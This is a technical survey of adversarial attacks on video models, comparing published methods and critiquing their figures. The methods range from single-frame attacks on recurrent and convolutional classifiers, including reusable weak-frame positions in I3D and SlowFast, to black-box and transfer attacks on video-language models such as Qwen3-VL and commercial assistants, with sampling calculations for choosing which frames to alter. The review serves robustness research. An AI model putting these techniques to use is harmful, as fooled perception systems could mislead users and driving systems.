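When the researchers could change all 40 frames, the perturbation ended up mostly in the early ones. In a clip of a crawling baby, the last 20 frames were almost unchanged, but the network still labelled each of them wrongly and classified the whole clip as basketball. The changes also got smaller over time under an ordinary Euclidean norm, which does not favour clean frames, so the l₂,₁ penalty cannot be the only reason for the pattern. When the researchers changed only the first eight frames, the network still mislabelled the clean frames that followed, although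 the last four frames regained their correct labels in one of the four clips shown. Multiplying Jacobians that shrink a change at each step would be expected to make its effect fade in this way.

The table below repeats the fooling rates and mean changes given earlier. Wei and colleagues calculate the mean by dividing the total change by "the number of pixels", without saying whether this includes pixels in clean frames. The last column shows how large the change in the altered frames would have to be if clean frames are included.

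| Altered frames | Fooling rate | Reported mean change | Mean change in altered frames if the average covers all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 | 77.3 |

A mean change of 77 on the 0–255 scale would be obvious, but the single altered frames that Wei and colleagues print look the same as the originals, so the average almost certainly covers only the altered frames. They do not state the scale either, but on a 0–1 scale a mean of 1.93 would wipe out the image. If the average does cover only the altered frames, multiplying it by the number of frames gives a total change of 2.8 for 40 frames and 4.9 for eight, so concentrating the attack in eight frames did not reduce the total.

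The altered frames were always the first in the clip, so the 59.7% result is for frame 1. A search over all 40 frames might have found a better one to alter.

To test whether memory carries the effect, Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on four networks and tried each perturbation on all four. Three networks had a recurrent layer (a plain recurrent network, an LSTM or a GRU), while the pooling network averaged over the frames instead. In these tests they altered the first 20 of the 40 frames.

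| Network attacked | Fooling rate with perturbation from pooling | From plain recurrent | From LSTM | From GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.3% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Plain recurrent | 84.1% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| LSTM | 96.8% | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GRU | 95.2% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that long memory helps a perturbation spread, which makes the LSTM and GRU easier to fool than the plain network. Perturbations computed on the pooling network fooled the LSTM more often than the pooling network itself, which strongly supports their conclusion.

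But the attack still fooled the pooling network, which has no memory, 87.3% of the time. This is not surprising, because half the frames were altered, and averaging dilutes that many far less than it would a single frame. Comparing the two networks with only one frame altered would have been a much better test of the memory explanation, but Wei and colleagues report a one-frame result only for the recurrent network.

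They also computed one universal perturbation, a fixed change meant to work on any video, by averaging the loss over the training videos. It fooled the network on 95.2% of test videos.

### Periodic weak frames in convolutional networks

Hwang and colleagues looked for the weak points of networks that have no recurrent layer. They took 4,000 clips from the Kinetics-400 test set, ten for each action, and attacked three convolutional models: I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, a deeper network that splits its three-dimensional filters into cheaper parts. For each of the 32 frame positions, they ran the 30-step sign-gradient attack on that frame alone. They then took the most vulnerable position in each model (frame 31 for I3D, 29 for SlowFast and 1 for ir-CSN) and measured these fooling rates:

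| Model | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

At a budget of 8 units out of 255, one frame was enough to change the label of more than nine clips in ten.

In I3D and SlowFast, the position of the frame mattered a great deal, and the weak positions came every four frames. For I3D they were frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31.

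The tested version of I3D begins with filters that span five frames and advance two frames at a time. The next layer keeps only every second result, leaving one filter position for every four frames. The trained weights are also largest for the latest frame, with average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 from the earliest of the five frames to the latest. If the network pads the start of the clip with two blank frames, as is usual for a five-frame filter, the remaining filters end at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on, which are exactly the weak positions. For example, frame 7 enters one remaining filter with a weight of 0.10 and the next with 0.01, while frame 5 enters only one, with a weight of 0.02.

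In SlowFast, the weak frames were spaced at the same interval for a different reason. The model's fast pathway processes all 32 frames, while its slow pathway processes every fourth frame, starting with the first. The weak frames, 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, are the ones that enter both pathways. A perturbation in any other frame can affect the output only through the fast pathway.

The first layers of ir-CSN advance one frame at a time and treat all frames alike. Its fooling rates varied much less from frame to frame than the other two models' did, with a minimum of 75.4% at ε = 16, and rose somewhat at the two ends of the clip. Hwang and colleagues think the blank padding there makes the perturbation stand out. The smaller variation supports their explanation for the other two models, but ir-CSN also has far more layers, which could also explain the difference. They did not retrain any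 network with a different stride to see whether the weak frames moved.

An attacker can find these positions without gradients. Adding random noise of up to 64 units to one frame at a time identified the same most vulnerable frame, and 100 clips were enough. The weak position therefore depends mainly on the network, so an attacker can find it once and reuse it on new clips. A perturbation computed for one weak frame also tended to work in another.

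### Visibility, universal perturbations and unknown alignment

Hwang and colleagues tested whether 15 people would notice the altered frame. They made 48 altered clips from four videos, using four budgets and three target models. Participants watched each altered clip and its original for three seconds each, in random order with a grey screen in between, and said whether they saw a difference. Some pairs consisted of two identical originals, to measure false alarms. Participants reported a difference less often for the altered pairs than for the identical ones, so there is no sign that they could see the perturbation. They noticed the larger changes in still images, and they easily spotted a flickering attack, which shifts the colour of every frame over time.

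The test is small, but the result is plausible for a frame that lasts a thirtieth of a second. Its relevance depends on how the video is checked, since a person reviewing uploaded videos might miss the frame but software that compares each frame with its neighbours might detect it.

Hwang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations for a single frame, using the gradient averaged over up to 1,500 videos, and tested them on 1,000 others. With ε = 32 and all 1,500 videos, the fooling rate exceeded 80% for all three models. Training the perturbation on all the weak positions together made it stronger. Trained this way on 500 or 1,000 videos, it fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker inserted it at only one position.

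This version can still fail if the model's 32-frame clip starts at an unexpected frame. Because the weak positions are four frames apart, the attacker can avoid this by adding the universal perturbation to four frames out of every 32, choosing frame numbers that leave the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 4. Frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 would work, and so would frames 1 to 4. Wherever the model's clip begins, exactly one of the four altered frames falls on a weak position. With perturbations computed from 1,000 videos, this four-frame version fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time.

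The universal perturbations needed budgets of 32 to 64, but the visibility test covered budgets only up to 16, so there is no evidence that viewers would fail to notice them.

### Memory or sampling structure

Hwang and colleagues argue that the method of Wei and colleagues relies on how an LSTM passes information forward, and so misses the weaknesses of newer convolutional models. When they ran it on their three models, it fooled I3D 81% of the time, SlowFast 72% and ir-CSN 68%. Their own attack had higher rates at ε = 4, but the two methods limit the perturbation differently, and Hwang and colleagues do not say how many frames they let the older method alter. The older method's rates are also quite high if, as they argue, it depends on a memory that these networks do not have.

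*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison, with recurrent and convolutional models attacked under the same conditions. The attack adds noise to a frame and shifts its pixels slightly, as if the camera had shaken. It chooses the frame using Bayesian optimization, a search method that needs few trials. The table gives fooling rates for one altered frame in 40-frame clips from UCF101.

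| Model | Method of Wei and colleagues, frame 1 | Method of Mu and colleagues, frame 1 | Method of Mu and colleagues, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 52.8% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| I3D | 10.1% | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 42.3% | 68.9% | 70.4% |

Choosing the frame made almost no difference for the LSTM but doubled the fooling rate for I3D. The search tended to pick early frames for the LSTM, so frame 1 was close to the best choice, while the chosen position varied for I3D. Mu and colleagues also tried every frame on 100 videos and got the same fooling rates as their search, so a poor search does not explain the small gain on the LSTM.

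The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different kinds of network. In a recurrent network, an early change can affect many later states, which favours the early frames that Wei and colleagues used. I3D carries no state from step to step, but its strides and uneven filters make some frames affect the output much more than others. Frame 1 is a poor choice in I3D, which would explain why the older method did so badly on it in this test. In both cases an attacker wants the frame with the largest derivative, and the architecture determines which frame that is.

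Memory does not seem to make a network easier to fool overall. Perturbing one frame fooled the LSTM model in only 57% of clips, even when the frame was well chosen, and fooled Inception-v3, an image network with no memory, in 70%. This is weak evidence, since Inception-v3 had a training accuracy of only 43% and may have classified many clips with low confidence before the attack. Mu and colleagues also penalized visible changes more heavily when attacking the LSTM, with a weight of 1.5 instead of 1.0.

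Mu and colleagues also tested whether perturbations of seven frames computed on one model would fool another. Perturbations computed on I3D fooled the LSTM 54.6% of the time, but those computed on the LSTM fooled I3D only 10.1% of the time. (Mu and colleagues describe the layout of their results in two conflicting ways, and these figures follow the reading that matches their discussion.) Perturbations computed on the LSTM and the GRU always fooled the plain recurrent network, whereas Wei and colleagues had found it the hardest of the three recurrent networks to fool. Mu and colleagues attribute their result to the plain network's low accuracy of 65%. It is therefore still unclear whether longer memory by itself makes a recurrent network more vulnerable.

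### Choosing key frames from the gradient

Bayesian optimization has to run the attack repeatedly to compare frames. The gradient offers a cheaper way, which Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*, presented at the 2022 ICASSP conference. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the clean clip through the model once, and compute the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to the features from the convolutional layers.
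2. Give each frame a weight by summing the gradient over its features. In a 3D convolutional network, where one feature map covers several frames, average over all the maps that contain the frame.
3. Take frames in descending order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold b.
4. Optimize the perturbation on those frames only.

The number of key frames thus varies from clip to clip: the attack selects only two if the influence is concentrated in them, and more if it is spread evenly. Xu and colleagues found b = 0.3 suitable for untargeted attacks and 0.4 for targeted ones. They also optimize only for changing the label while it is still correct, and only for shrinking the perturbation once the label is wrong.

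On 16-frame clips from UCF101, every method tested eventually fooled the models every time, but the methods differed in how many iterations they needed and how much they changed the video. Against C3D, the 3D convolutional network of Tran and colleagues, gradient-based frame selection needed 114 iterations on average, while a fixed selection in the style of Wei and colleagues needed 144. Against a recurrent model, the averages were 35 and 51. The mean change was also smaller with gradient-based selection, by 28% on C3D and 33% on the recurrent model. This mean covers the whole video, including clean frames, so it is not comparable with the 0.07 to 1.93 that Wei and colleagues report.

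The gradient-based method left about 80% of frames clean, compared with 75% for the fixed choice, so it altered roughly three frames instead of four. Xu and colleagues define this percentage as the share of altered frames, but it must be the share left clean, because it falls when they add key frames by raising b.

For targeted attacks on C3D, the reduction in iterations shrank to 5%. Xu and colleagues explain that the key frames change as the perturbation grows, while their method chooses them only once. Recomputing the weights every few steps would address this but would require more backward passes. The sum in step 2 also lets positive and negative gradients cancel. If a frame has two features with derivatives of 3 and −3, its weight is zero, even though moving them in opposite directions would make both contribute to the attack. Summing absolute values would avoid this.

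Choosing the frames that differ most from their predecessors worked worse than a fixed choice, taking 163 iterations on C3D. Visible motion is evidently a poor guide to what a classifier relies on. In *FMM-Attack*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) nevertheless chose frames by motion when they adapted the l₂,₁ objective and frame mask to language models that answer questions about video. They report that altering fewer than 20% of frames can make such a model give wrong or garbled answers. But their main comparison with other attacks alters every frame, so it gives little evidence of how well choosing frames by motion works.

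### Measurements on current models

The classifiers in these experiments are now old. *VCR-Bench*, by Plinskiy and colleagues, includes many of their successors. The iterative sign-gradient attack fooled the models in the benchmark 93.0% of the time on average at ε = 8. Averaged over all the attacks tested, some of them much weaker, the fooling rate was 66.1% for Bertasius and colleagues' TimeSformer, 62.0% for Video Swin and 66.0% for VideoMAEv2. These transformers fall in the middle of the range for convolutional models, so replacing convolution with attention has not removed the vulnerability. The benchmark does not break down its results by frame.

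The closest recent counterpart to a one-frame attack appears in *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026). It targets SAM2, a transformer that follows an object through a video after a user marks it in the first frame. SAM2 keeps features from earlier frames in a memory bank and uses them to outline the object in each new frame. The attack altered only the marked frame, with a budget of 4/255, and the average segmentation score over four datasets fell from 87.15 to 19.56 out of 100.

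The attack processes two copies of the video in parallel, one clean and one altered, and looks for other regions that the model might confuse with the object. It then optimizes the perturbation to weaken the model's response to the object and strengthen its response to those regions. When the attacker used only the first frame to compute the perturbation, the score still fell to 22.00, so access to later frames added little.

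Altering every frame did less damage than altering only the first. With the same budget of 4/255, perturbing the whole video left a score of 62.03, and doubling the budget lowered it only to 50.97. This was possible because the whole-video attack had to use the same perturbation in every frame. An attacker who could change each frame separately could always match the one-frame result by leaving the other frames alone. The comparison shows how much the model depends on the first frame, which supplies the description of the object for all later frames. Memory and structure both contribute, because the design gives the first frame a special role in the memory, which carries the damage forward.

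Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, had concluded the opposite, that attacking a single video frame has little effect on SAM2. They used DarkSAM, an attack designed for SAM2's image-only predecessor, to compute a perturbation on the first frame, and added it to the later frames too. Segmentation remained fairly accurate at perturbation budgets as high as 32/255. Noise in a randomly chosen middle frame also had little effect, but disturbing the stored features of several past frames did noticeable harm.

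Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the strength of the attacks. When Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted DarkSAM to the first frame, the score fell only to 57.57, whereas an attack designed for the first frame of a video lowered it to 24.52. The failure of an attack borrowed from still images is therefore weak evidence that a better one would fail. The two groups also used different model sizes and marked the object in different ways. Zhou and colleagues' finding about middle frames may still hold, since Gebremedhin and colleagues did not attack a middle frame on its own.

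*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes an attack on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about video. The test clips were five seconds long and contained 150 frames. The model samples two frames a second, so the attack altered only the ten frames it processes. The attack adjusts the pixels until the features at each position in the image resemble those of a different video chosen by the attacker. With pixel changes of at most one unit out of 255, the model named the attacker's chosen content, confirmed that it was present and denied the original content in 35.9% of the 128 video pairs.

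This attack has a temporal sparsity of 93% when measured on the file, so someone inspecting the file would find most of it untouched. But the attack changes every frame that the model reads, so its sparsity on the model's input is zero. The result therefore does not show that a few bad frames among many good ones can mislead the model.

State space models have received less attention. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) reports that a strong iterative white-box attack reduced the accuracy of nearly all the models tested almost to zero, but these were image classifiers. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that earlier work had not designed any attacks for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their sub-networks.

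No one appears to have repeated the experiment by Hwang and colleagues on video transformers or on state space models that classify video, with one frame altered at a time, every position tested and a fixed budget. It is therefore unknown whether these models have weak positions that an attacker could find once and reuse, or whether the best frame to attack depends mostly on the clip.

### What a stored-clip test leaves out

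These experiments usually feed the altered values straight into the model, but just saving the clip can undo some of the changes. Ordinary video stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a unit. When Wei and colleagues spread their perturbation over all 40 frames, the mean change was 0.07. Rounding would probably remove most of it unless it was concentrated in a small share of the pixels, and they do not say whether they rounded the values before testing. Zhang and colleagues tested on whole-number values, but not after compression. Mu and colleagues found that added noise may stop working after the video is compressed and decompressed, while their pixel shifts still worked.

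The attacker also needs to know which frames the model will read. The attack on Qwen3-VL works only if the model samples at the rate the attacker expected, because at another rate it would pick up unaltered frames. Hwang and colleagues handled an unknown starting point, but only with larger perturbations and for models with a known interval between weak frames.

A stored clip also has a fixed beginning and end, and the test counts one answer per clip. A system processing continuous video would classify overlapping windows of frames. At 30 frames a second, an altered frame stays within a 32-frame window for just over a second, and its position changes each time the window moves. If I3D gave a new answer at every frame, the altered frame would be in a weak position in about one window in four. The label might then flicker between right and wrong, and averaging recent answers could remove the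 errors. A recurrent network that runs without resetting its state has no such window, so how long the error lasted would depend on how long the change affected the state.

The 30-step attack is also hard to run on a live stream, because it needs 30 forward and backward passes through the model and each gradient uses the whole clip, including frames that do not exist yet.

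## Experiments without access to the model's internals

Without the model's weights, an attacker has to estimate gradients from queries or rely on perturbations that transfer from another model. Work on query attacks has focused heavily on choosing which frames to perturb, to reduce the number of queries. The recent transfer attacks described below don't query the victim model at all, but they alter every frame.

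### Working back from a clip of another class

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one value at a time and watch the output. A 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels has 602,112 values, so one gradient would take over 600,000 queries. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, avoid this by testing random directions and altering a smaller part of the video. Their attacker sees only the model's top label and its probability.

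They build on Opt-attack, a method for image classifiers that begins with a large change and makes it smaller. Let x be the clean clip and θ a direction of length 1 in the space of all clips. The function g(θ) is the distance from x, in direction θ, at which the label changes. The attack searches for the direction with the smallest g(θ) and outputs x + g(θ)θ. For video, it works as follows:

1. Take a clip x̂ of another class. The starting perturbation is p = x̂ − x, which turns x into x̂ when added in full.
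2. For each frame t, put the original frame back, leave the rest of p in place and query the model. If the label is still wrong, record its probability.
3. Rank the frames by this probability. If the model is still confident in the wrong label after frame t is back to normal, the attack hardly needs frame t.
4. Starting with the least important frame, restore one frame at a time. Leave it restored if the label stays wrong and the mean change per pixel either stays below a limit ω or gets smaller.
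5. Within each frame, confine the perturbation to the most conspicuous regions, which a standard image-processing routine finds without querying the model.
6. Estimate the gradient of g from the model's outputs, adjust θ to reduce g, and repeat.

Step 2 can be wrong about frames that duplicate each other. If two frames of x̂ look alike, restoring either one may change little, even though restoring both brings back the correct label. Step 4 guards against this by querying the model after each restoration.

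The estimate in step 6 is

ĝ = u · [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β,

where u is a random direction and β is 0.005. The attack averages the estimate over 20 random directions. Each value of g takes several queries, because the attack has to search along a line for the point where the label changes. If that takes ten queries, one update of θ costs about 200.

Wei, Chen and colleagues tested the method on UCF101 and on HMDB-51, a set of about 7,000 clips showing 51 human actions. They attacked two models, C3D and a recurrent network like that of Donahue and colleagues. Every attack eventually succeeded, so the table compares the median number of queries each method needed for untargeted attacks, with the change relative to plain Opt-attack in brackets.

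| Model and dataset | Opt-attack on all frames | Selected frames | Selected frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 17,998 | 16,292 (−9%) | 12,940 (−28%) |
| Recurrent, UCF101 | 12,360 | 14,714 (+19%) | 8,422 (−32%) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,510 | 13,537 (−7%) | 10,616 (−27%) |
| Recurrent, HMDB-51 | 18,655 | 15,370 (−18%) | 13,312 (−29%) |

The abstract's figure of "more than 28%" is thus slightly too high for C3D on HMDB-51. Achieving that reduction also requires selecting both frames and regions. Selecting frames alone saved far fewer queries, and on one of the four combinations it increased the number needed. For targeted attacks on C3D with UCF101, the median rose from 207,945 queries to 313,229, because choosing the frames used about 40% of the queries.

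Even with frame selection, the attack also changed 12 or 13 of the 16 frames, leaving only 17% to 27% clean. This was largely because the researchers chose to impose a limit, ω. When they removed it in a trial on 30 videos, the attack changed an average of 2.6 frames, still fooled C3D every time and needed slightly fewer queries (14,382 instead of 16,085). They kept the limit because removing it doubled the mean change in the altered frames, from 4 to 8 units out of 255. The setting without the limit is the relevant one for an attacker who can reach only a few frames.

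### Learning which frames to alter

Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the heuristic method chooses the frames before the main attack starts, so the attack's results cannot improve the choice. They instead trained a small recurrent network, called the agent, to choose frames by trial and error. With 16 frames, there are 65,536 possible selections, too many to try one by one. The agent takes features of all the frames as input and gives each frame a probability of selection, and a random draw for each frame then decides whether it is selected. The attack perturbs the selected frames, and its result is used as a reward to adjust the agent.

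The reward rises as the mean perturbation shrinks and drops to −1 if the attack needs more than 30,000 queries. Two further terms favour frames that differ from one another and that together represent the whole clip.

To perturb the chosen frames, Yan and colleagues estimate the gradient by adding n random noise patterns δᵢ to the clip and weighting each pattern by the probability P that the model then gives to label y:

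∇ ≈ (1/σn) Σ δᵢ P(y | x + σδᵢ).

The noise comes in pairs with opposite signs, and σ sets its strength. The attack then takes a sign-gradient step. With n = 48, an attack that uses 9,400 queries takes fewer than 200 steps. The attack starts from a perturbation computed on an ordinary image classifier, so it also relies a little on transfer.

They also tested a simpler agent that gets no feedback from the attack. It learns only to pick varied, representative frames, up to a preset share. The table gives the average number of queries and the fooling rate for untargeted attacks, each capped at 30,000 queries.

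| Model and dataset | Heuristic method | Agent without feedback | Agent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 13,610; 79% | 8,368; 83% | 9,402; 86% |
| Recurrent, UCF101 | 9,460; 49% | 4,132; 68% | 6,132; 63% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 11,871; 78% | 10,728; 94% | 24,949; 98% |
| Recurrent, HMDB-51 | 15,663; 66% | 10,892; 68% | 18,868; 64% |

Both agents usually did better than the heuristic method, and they altered fewer frames. With feedback, the attack changed six to eight of the 16 frames on average. But the agent without feedback used fewer queries in all four tests and had a higher fooling rate in two, which weakens the argument that frame selection needs feedback from the attack. Feedback did reduce the mean perturbation in three of the four tests.

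That reduction should be interpreted with care because the mean includes clean frames. In a test on 20 videos, perturbing every frame without an agent gave a mean change of 6.5 units, while the full method gave 1.9 and left 75% of frames clean. Dividing 1.9 by the share of altered frames gives about 7.3, so the agent reduced the number of altered frames but did not reduce the average change to each one. Yan and colleagues did not compare the agent with choosing the same number of frames at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from picking good frames.

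Targeted attacks remained difficult. Within 60,000 queries, the agent with feedback succeeded on 32% to 41% of videos, while the heuristic method and Opt-attack succeeded on none. These results are consistent with the medians of well over 100,000 queries that Wei, Chen and colleagues had reported for their targeted attacks.

### Choosing frames and regions together

AstFocus, a method from 2023, uses one agent to choose frames and another to choose patches within them. The agents share a reward, and the attack estimates gradients from random noise, much as Yan and colleagues do. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses two agents but does not estimate gradients. One agent decides for each frame whether to alter it. The other picks a large patch in the frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds a fixed kind of distortion to the smaller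 patch (Gaussian noise, blur or "dead" pixels), queries the model and repeats until the label changes. It then tries to undo the distortions that matter least, as long as the label stays wrong.

The 2025 paper also compares the methods under the same limit of 10,000 queries. The table shows its results on UCF101 for C3D and SlowFast. The mean change is per pixel over the whole video. The second row is for a 2022 journal version of Yan and colleagues' method.

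| Method | C3D: queries | C3D: mean change | C3D: fooling rate | SlowFast: queries | SlowFast: mean change | SlowFast: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 14,160 | 6.3 | 30% | 12,776 | 5.9 | 34% |
| Single agent | 9,507 | 3.0 | 42% | 8,642 | 3.2 | 58% |
| AstFocus | 4,224 | 4.0 | 90% | 1,435 | 4.3 | 93% |
| Two agents, noise | 2,829 | 5.7 | 96% | 852 | 2.4 | 86% |
| Two agents, blur | 1,783 | 2.3 | 90% | 935 | 0.7 | 89% |

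Attacks need far fewer queries than they did in 2019. A lower cap also explains much of the heuristic method's poor results here. Its own median on C3D was 12,940 queries, so a cap of 10,000 would stop more than half of its attacks before they finished.

AstFocus and the two-agent method are harder to rank. The two-agent method needed fewer queries, but AstFocus had higher fooling rates on SlowFast and on the other two models in the comparison, both of which combine features from sampled frames. Some of the query averages also seem to be wrong or to follow different rules. The heuristic method's averages exceed the stated query cap. For the two-agent method with noise, 14% of attacks on SlowFast failed. If each of those had run to the cap, they alone would have added 1,400 queries to the average, but the reported average is 852. Either the average leaves out failed attacks or these attacks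 stopped early.

The averages also leave out the queries used in training. They cover only test videos, but the agents learn by querying the victim model on the training videos. UCF101's training set has about 9,300 clips, so at 100 queries per clip, training would take almost a million queries. An attacker who wants to alter many clips can spread these queries across them, but for a single clip the older methods might well need fewer queries in total.

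In a test of the separate parts, the agent that chooses regions needed 136 queries on its own, and adding the agent that chooses frames cut this by 19%, to 110. The paper does not report how many frames were altered. The number cannot be inferred from the mean change, since a small average could come from a few heavily altered frames or from small patches in all of them.

None of these methods uses the periodic weak frames that Hwang and colleagues found in SlowFast and I3D. An attacker who knew a model's fixed pattern of weak frames would not need to search separately for key frames.

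### Transfer without queries

Perturbations of part of a clip often transfer between recurrent networks, but newer attacks target a wider range of models. The attacker computes the perturbation on a model called the surrogate.

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses no queries and no repeated optimization. It takes any video, finds the frame with the most motion and runs a surrogate model on that frame to map the features that most influence the surrogate's prediction. It then scales this map down and adds the same copy to every frame of the target clip.

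On 100 clips from each of UCF101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, the attack fooled C3D and I3D 70% to 74% of the time when the map came from a model of the same design trained on the same data. The fooling rate dropped surprisingly little, to between 64% and 68%, when the map came from the other design. The second result is the better measure of transfer, because having a model with the same design and training data is close to having the victim's weights.

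The perturbation is fairly strong. Tang, Xiao and colleagues report a signal-to-noise measure of 28.6 to 30.2 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 to 9.5 units out of 255. Many other attacks use a budget of ε = 8, which limits the change in any value to 8. Tang, Xiao and colleagues do not report how often random noise of the same strength would change the label.

On C3D, the fooling rate was 70% when the map came from the frame with the most motion and 53% when it came from a random frame. This does not contradict the finding by Xu and colleagues that motion is a poor guide to key frames, because this attack uses motion only to choose where the pattern comes from and then adds the pattern to every frame.

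Many developers of video models start from a freely available encoder, a network that turns frames into features, and train a model for their own task on top of it. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Transferable Video Attack, which alters a video to attack the encoder and then passes it to the finished model. The attack requires no task labels or queries to that model.

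The attack raises the sum of three losses by repeated sign-gradient steps with momentum, which means that each step also uses the direction of earlier ones. The first loss is the distance between the clean and altered features. The second compares features across frames, and raising it makes each altered frame resemble its own clean version less than it resembles other frames. The third is

L_TC = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)],

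where zₜ holds the altered features of frame t. Raising it makes neighbouring frames look less alike to the encoder. This last loss compares frames with each other, but the attack itself is dense, changing every frame by up to ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on 24 tasks, including temporal action detection, in which a model finds when each action in a long video starts and ends. The surrogate was the video encoder VideoMAE-Base. On one dataset, three detectors that use a fixed encoder fell from scores of about 50 out of 100 to below 0.5, and a fourth, which adjusts the encoder during training, fell from 53.2 to 4.1. An ordinary momentum attack on the same encoder lowered the first three to about 7 and the fourth to 19.2. Most of the damage therefore came from knowing the encoder, and the new losses added the rest.

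The other 23 tasks involve answering questions about video. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over each benchmark's tasks.

| Surrogate encoder | Victim model | Benchmark | Best rival attack | Transferable Video Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | MVBench, 20 tasks | 29.5% | 42.1% |
| LanguageBind | Video-LLaVA | SEEDBench, 3 tasks | 33.3% | 53.9% |
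| QFormer | VideoChat2 | SEEDBench, 3 tasks | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | MVBench, 20 tasks | 51.5% | 52.8% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | SEEDBench, 3 tasks | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The attack's advantage over simpler ones is large for Video-LLaVA but only one to three points for the other two models. The averages also cover tasks with very different results. With Video-LLaVA on MVBench, the attack overturned 79% of correct answers about fine-grained actions, but 18% of those about the direction of movement and under 8% of those about navigation from a first-person view. The last two tasks are closer to what a driving system has to do.

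In all these tests the victim contains the surrogate encoder or an adjusted version of it, so the attacker knows a large part of the model. The tests on commercial models come closer to a real black-box attack. With SigLIP as the surrogate and ε raised to 16, the attack overturned 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. These figures come from at most 100 videos, and the tests did not include random noise as a control. Newer models have since replaced both systems.

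### When the model reads only some of the frames

A classifier that takes 16 or 32 frames usually processes all of them. Video-language models, including those that some driving systems build on, often process only a small sample of the frames in a long clip to save computation, so they may skip every altered frame.

Suppose a model draws 8 frames at random from a ten-second clip of 300. If the attacker alters one frame, the chance that the model reads it is 8/300, or 2.7%. If the attacker alters m frames, the chance that the model reads at least one of them is

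1 − C(300 − m, 8) / C(300, 8),

where C(n, 8) is the number of ways to choose 8 frames out of n. For m = 30 this is about 57%. Altering a tenth of the video therefore still leaves the attacker with a 43% chance of having no effect at all.

An attack can also fail after the model reads an altered frame. With 30 altered frames, the model reads exactly one of them 39% of the time, two or more about 19% of the time, and four or more, half of its sample, only 0.4% of the time. To be 95% sure that the model reads at least one altered frame, the attacker has to alter 93, nearly a third of the clip.

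Random sampling is the worst case for the attacker. Many models take frames at regular intervals, and an attacker who knows the interval and the starting point can alter exactly the frames that the model reads, as in the attack on Qwen3-VL. Regular sampling helps even an attacker who doesn't know the starting point. If the model reads every 37th or 38th frame, any block of 38 consecutive frames between the first and last sampled frames contains at least one that the model reads. Altering such a block therefore guarantees that the model reads an altered frame, whereas under random sampling the attacker must alter 93 frames for a 95% chance.

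Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *CAVALRY-V* that models may also sample frames at scene changes or by learned importance. They argue, without testing it, that altering only specific frames may therefore fail on a model that samples differently. Their own attack trains a network to perturb every frame in a single pass, and the trained network takes seconds to process a video several minutes long. They train it using a small open model, InternVL-2.5-1B, as the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of ε = 16.

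Its effect on commercial models was modest. On a benchmark of questions about video, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 1.88 to 1.70 (10%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.59 to 1.39 (13%). The abstract's "22.8% average improvement" means that, averaged over seven models, the attack lowered scores by 22.8% more than the best rival attack did. The drops may have been small because models could answer some questions without relying much on the video. This is presumably how one model under attack still correctly explained non-Newtonian fluids.

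The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash look much weaker here than in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but the two measures differ. Lu and colleagues count only correct answers that became wrong. A benchmark average also includes answers that were wrong from the start, and answers that happen to improve offset some of the losses. Still, the scores fell only slightly even though the attack altered every frame with twice the usual budget, so an attack on a few frames with the same surrogate would probably do less.

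Once the model has read an altered frame, pooling can dilute the change, as averaging does in simpler classifiers. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling and pooling together filter out changes to individual frames, so they place the same patch in the bottom right corner of every frame. Their white-box attack aims to slow the model down by making it produce very long answers, which could matter for a driving system waiting for a quick yes or no.

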